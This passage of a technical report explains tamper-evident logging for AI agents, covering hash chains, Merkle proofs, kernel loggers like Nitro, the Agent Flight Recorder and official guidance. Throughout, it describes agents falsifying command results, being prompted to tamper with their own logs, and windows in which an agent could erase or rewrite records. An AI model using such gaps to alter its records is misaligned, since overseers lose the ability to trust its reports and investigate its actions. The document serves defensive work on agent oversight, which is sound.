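The log server signs and publishes the root. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the server sends an auditor the entry along with h1 and h34. The auditor hashes the entry to get h2, combines it with h1 to get h12, combines that with h34 and compares the result with the signed root. The auditor doesn't need to see the other three entries. For a log of 80 million events, the proof took 3 kilobytes, compared with about 800 megabytes for a hash chain.

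The server signs a new root whenever it adds an entry. A dishonest server could go back to an old version of the record and continue from there with a different history. To detect this, an auditor who holds an old root and a new one can request a second kind of proof, a small set of hashes from which the auditor can recompute both roots. If the server changed an early entry after signing the old root, it can't supply these hashes.

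These proofs work only if somebody requests them. Whoever controls the server can safely alter an entry they know nobody will audit. Crosby and Wallach require programs that submit entries to pass the signed roots to auditors immediately, and they assume at least one auditor is honest. Auditors also have to compare the roots they receive, in case the server shows different histories to different people. Public logs of software releases need the same comparison.

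The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 if other hardware computed the signatures. An agent that runs a few commands a second would not come close to these limits, but a log of every system call on a busy server might.

### Changed, missing and false entries

People who rely on a log usually want three things from it, and cryptography provides them to very different degrees.

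| Desired property | What cryptography provides | How it could fail on the test server |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can change past entries unnoticed | Full protection, if a key or summary is out of the agent's reach | The agent rewrites entry 2 |
| Nobody can withhold entries unnoticed | Detection of gaps between recorded entries | The agent acts through a tool that the software does not record |
| Entries were true when written | No protection | The software records a false command result |

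Removing an entry from between two others breaks the chain. If the software also writes an entry every minute, a long gap between entries shows that logging stopped, though the cause might be a crash. An action that was never logged leaves no gap.

A false log entry can have a valid tag and a correct place in the hash chain. Schneier and Kelsey wrote that after an intruder takes control, the machine will log whatever the intruder wants. An agent may also be able to falsify entries without controlling the logging software. At OpenAI in July 2026, agents falsified command results before the harness recorded them, so a hash chain would have preserved the false text. Investigators can test such an entry only against evidence outside the log, such as network records or the state of the disk.

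### Moving the log out of reach

The simplest protection is to send each entry to another machine as soon as it is written. Schneier and Kelsey say their scheme is useful only where no connection is fast and reliable enough for this. They add that cryptography can detect deletion, but preventing it requires a medium that cannot be erased, such as a write-once disc or paper. The astronomer Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

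Even over a fast connection, there is a short delay before an action's log entry reaches safe storage. Linux's standard audit system queues entries before writing them to disk, and researchers showed in 2020 that an intruder could gain root access and alter the evidence while it was still in the queue. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes several designs that use hardware to protect entries during this delay. HardLog and OmniLog make the server wait while a separate small computer stores each entry. NoDrop uses a feature of Intel processors to isolate the memory that holds the log. SGX-Log and Custos protect the logging code inside an Intel SGX enclave, so they depend on hardware that attacks such as TEE.fail have broken.

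Waiting for every entry slows a server down, so Zhao and colleagues built Nitro, a software system that uses eBPF to record 68 kinds of system call inside the Linux kernel. Nitro signs each entry immediately, then replaces the key, and moves the entry to disk later. An intruder who needs several system calls to gain root access therefore cannot forge the entries for those calls afterwards.

Nitro gives each processor core its own key and running tag so that the cores can sign at the same time. It occasionally saves an encrypted copy of a tag, which lets an auditor work out how much of an altered log is still genuine. An earlier system, KennyLoggings, stored its tags unencrypted, so an intruder could delete the latest entries and put back an older tag that matched the remaining entries.

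The researchers tested Nitro on a virtual machine with 36 processor cores, using seven demanding workloads that included a simulated mail server and compiling the Linux kernel. Some of the systems they compared could not keep up and discarded entries:

| System | Tamper-evident | Log data lost across the seven workloads |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31% to 98% |
| eAudit with signing added | Yes | 10% to 52% |
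| eAudit | No | 0% to 5% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0% to 2% |

QuickLog2 lost enough entries to ruin an investigation even if nobody had tampered with the log. It also added between 16% and 895% to the workload's processor time. Nitro's overhead was 10 to 25 times lower on the demanding workloads and 2 to 10 times lower on everyday programs such as a web browser. In a separate comparison, Nitro's overhead was on average more than 10 times lower than NoDrop's, although NoDrop guarantees no lost entries.

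Zhao and colleagues also replayed two kinds of attack 20 times each. Nitro detected every alteration and correctly identified the entries that were still genuine. For this test, it saved a tag after every entry, more often than it normally does.

Nitro cannot stop an intruder from wiping the log. The prototype moves entries out of each core's memory every 200 milliseconds and out of the kernel every second, so an agent with root access could erase roughly the last 1.2 seconds of entries before they reached the disk, and could erase the disk too. An auditor would detect the loss but could not recover the contents, so each entry is at risk until the server copies it to another machine. Zhao and colleagues suggest combining Nitro with a device like HardLog, which would store signed entries permanently after a short delay.

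### The logs that agents keep now

Common AI agents have much weaker protection. In May 2026, Pirch and colleagues reported that most agents write a plain text log that their own tools or add-ons can overwrite. They tested this by sending each of the four agents mentioned earlier chat messages that told it to tamper with its log files. They counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of three attempts.

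The attack succeeded on OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw, and failed on Nanobot. IronClaw's developers had made security a main goal. NemoClaw runs the whole agent in a sandbox, but a sandbox does not protect a log that is inside it. To judge the results, the researchers ran each agent in a virtual machine and recorded its actions from the kernel instead of relying on the agent's logs.

One recommendation is to let only the agent's core software write to the log, and to make the storage append-only or tamper-evident. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) similarly lists tamper-evident logs that span many sessions as infrastructure that agents lack. Such logs would help reveal behaviour that changes too gradually to stand out in one session.

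### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine a hash chain, a tree and an outside copy in a log designed for agents. The recorder intercepts each tool call and stores eight kinds of information:

- the action the model proposed
- the safety rules that applied and their verdicts
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
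- the documents and earlier results the agent had used
- hashes of the agent's code and tools
- the agent, if any, that delegated the task

The recorder links the events in a chain and groups them into batches, typically of 100. It builds a tree over each batch and combines the top hash, M(t), with the value for the previous batch:

R(t) = H(M(t) || R(t−1))

It then publishes the 32-byte value R(t) on a public blockchain, a shared record that many independent computers maintain. This step is called anchoring. Anyone who later receives an event and its proof can check them against the published value without trusting the company that ran the agent.

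To test the recorder, the researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten positions, including the last two:

| Kind of tampering | Chain only | Chain and trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering events | 100% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% detected | 0% | 100% |

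The chain alone missed changes to the final event, because no later event contained its hash. There were no false alarms. The high scores without anchoring apply only to simple tampering. An agent that also rebuilt every later hash, as in the four-entry example, would have produced a consistent log, and anchoring is the only part of the design that would have exposed the change.

Recording an event adds little overhead. It took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Closing a batch took about 30 milliseconds. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost an estimated $2.30 on a low-cost network built on the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

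Batch size determines how much an agent could rewrite. At one event a second, a batch of 100 leaves up to 100 seconds of events not yet covered by a published value. If an agent took over the recorder's machine 40 seconds into a batch, it could replace the events from those 40 seconds before the recorder published a value for them. Batches of 10 would shorten the window to 10 seconds and raise the cost to about $23. Batches of 1,000 would cost 23 cents but leave a window of about 17 minutes. The published value cannot restore a deleted log, so someone has to keep a full copy on another machine.

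Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that the recorder does not guarantee a complete record. If an action bypasses the software that intercepts tool calls, nothing is recorded and no check fails. They suggest running that software in a protected environment and attesting it, so that outsiders could confirm it was the published version. They have not built this, but it would make the software harder to bypass. The survey of agent security proposes something similar but warns that adapting protected hardware to the software that runs large models is a significant engineering challenge.

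The recorder also leaves out the model's reasoning. The researchers argue that reasoning varies between models and raises privacy concerns, and that contracts may forbid logging it. But the agents' reasoning was one of the main sources of evidence in the July incident at OpenAI. A company that wanted to keep such evidence would need to protect it separately.

### What official guidance requires

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log an agent's inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. Companies that deploy agents should make the logs tamper-evident, protect them, and set up alerts based on them. When several agents work together, whoever runs the orchestration layer is responsible for keeping their records consistent.

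According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, but does not require cryptographic protection for those records. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a person, limit it to what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three.

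Otsuka and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that a NIST concept paper relevant to agent identity identified five focus areas but gave no guidance on implementation. A company following the NIST paper would still have to decide where to keep its logging keys and how often to copy its logs to another machine.
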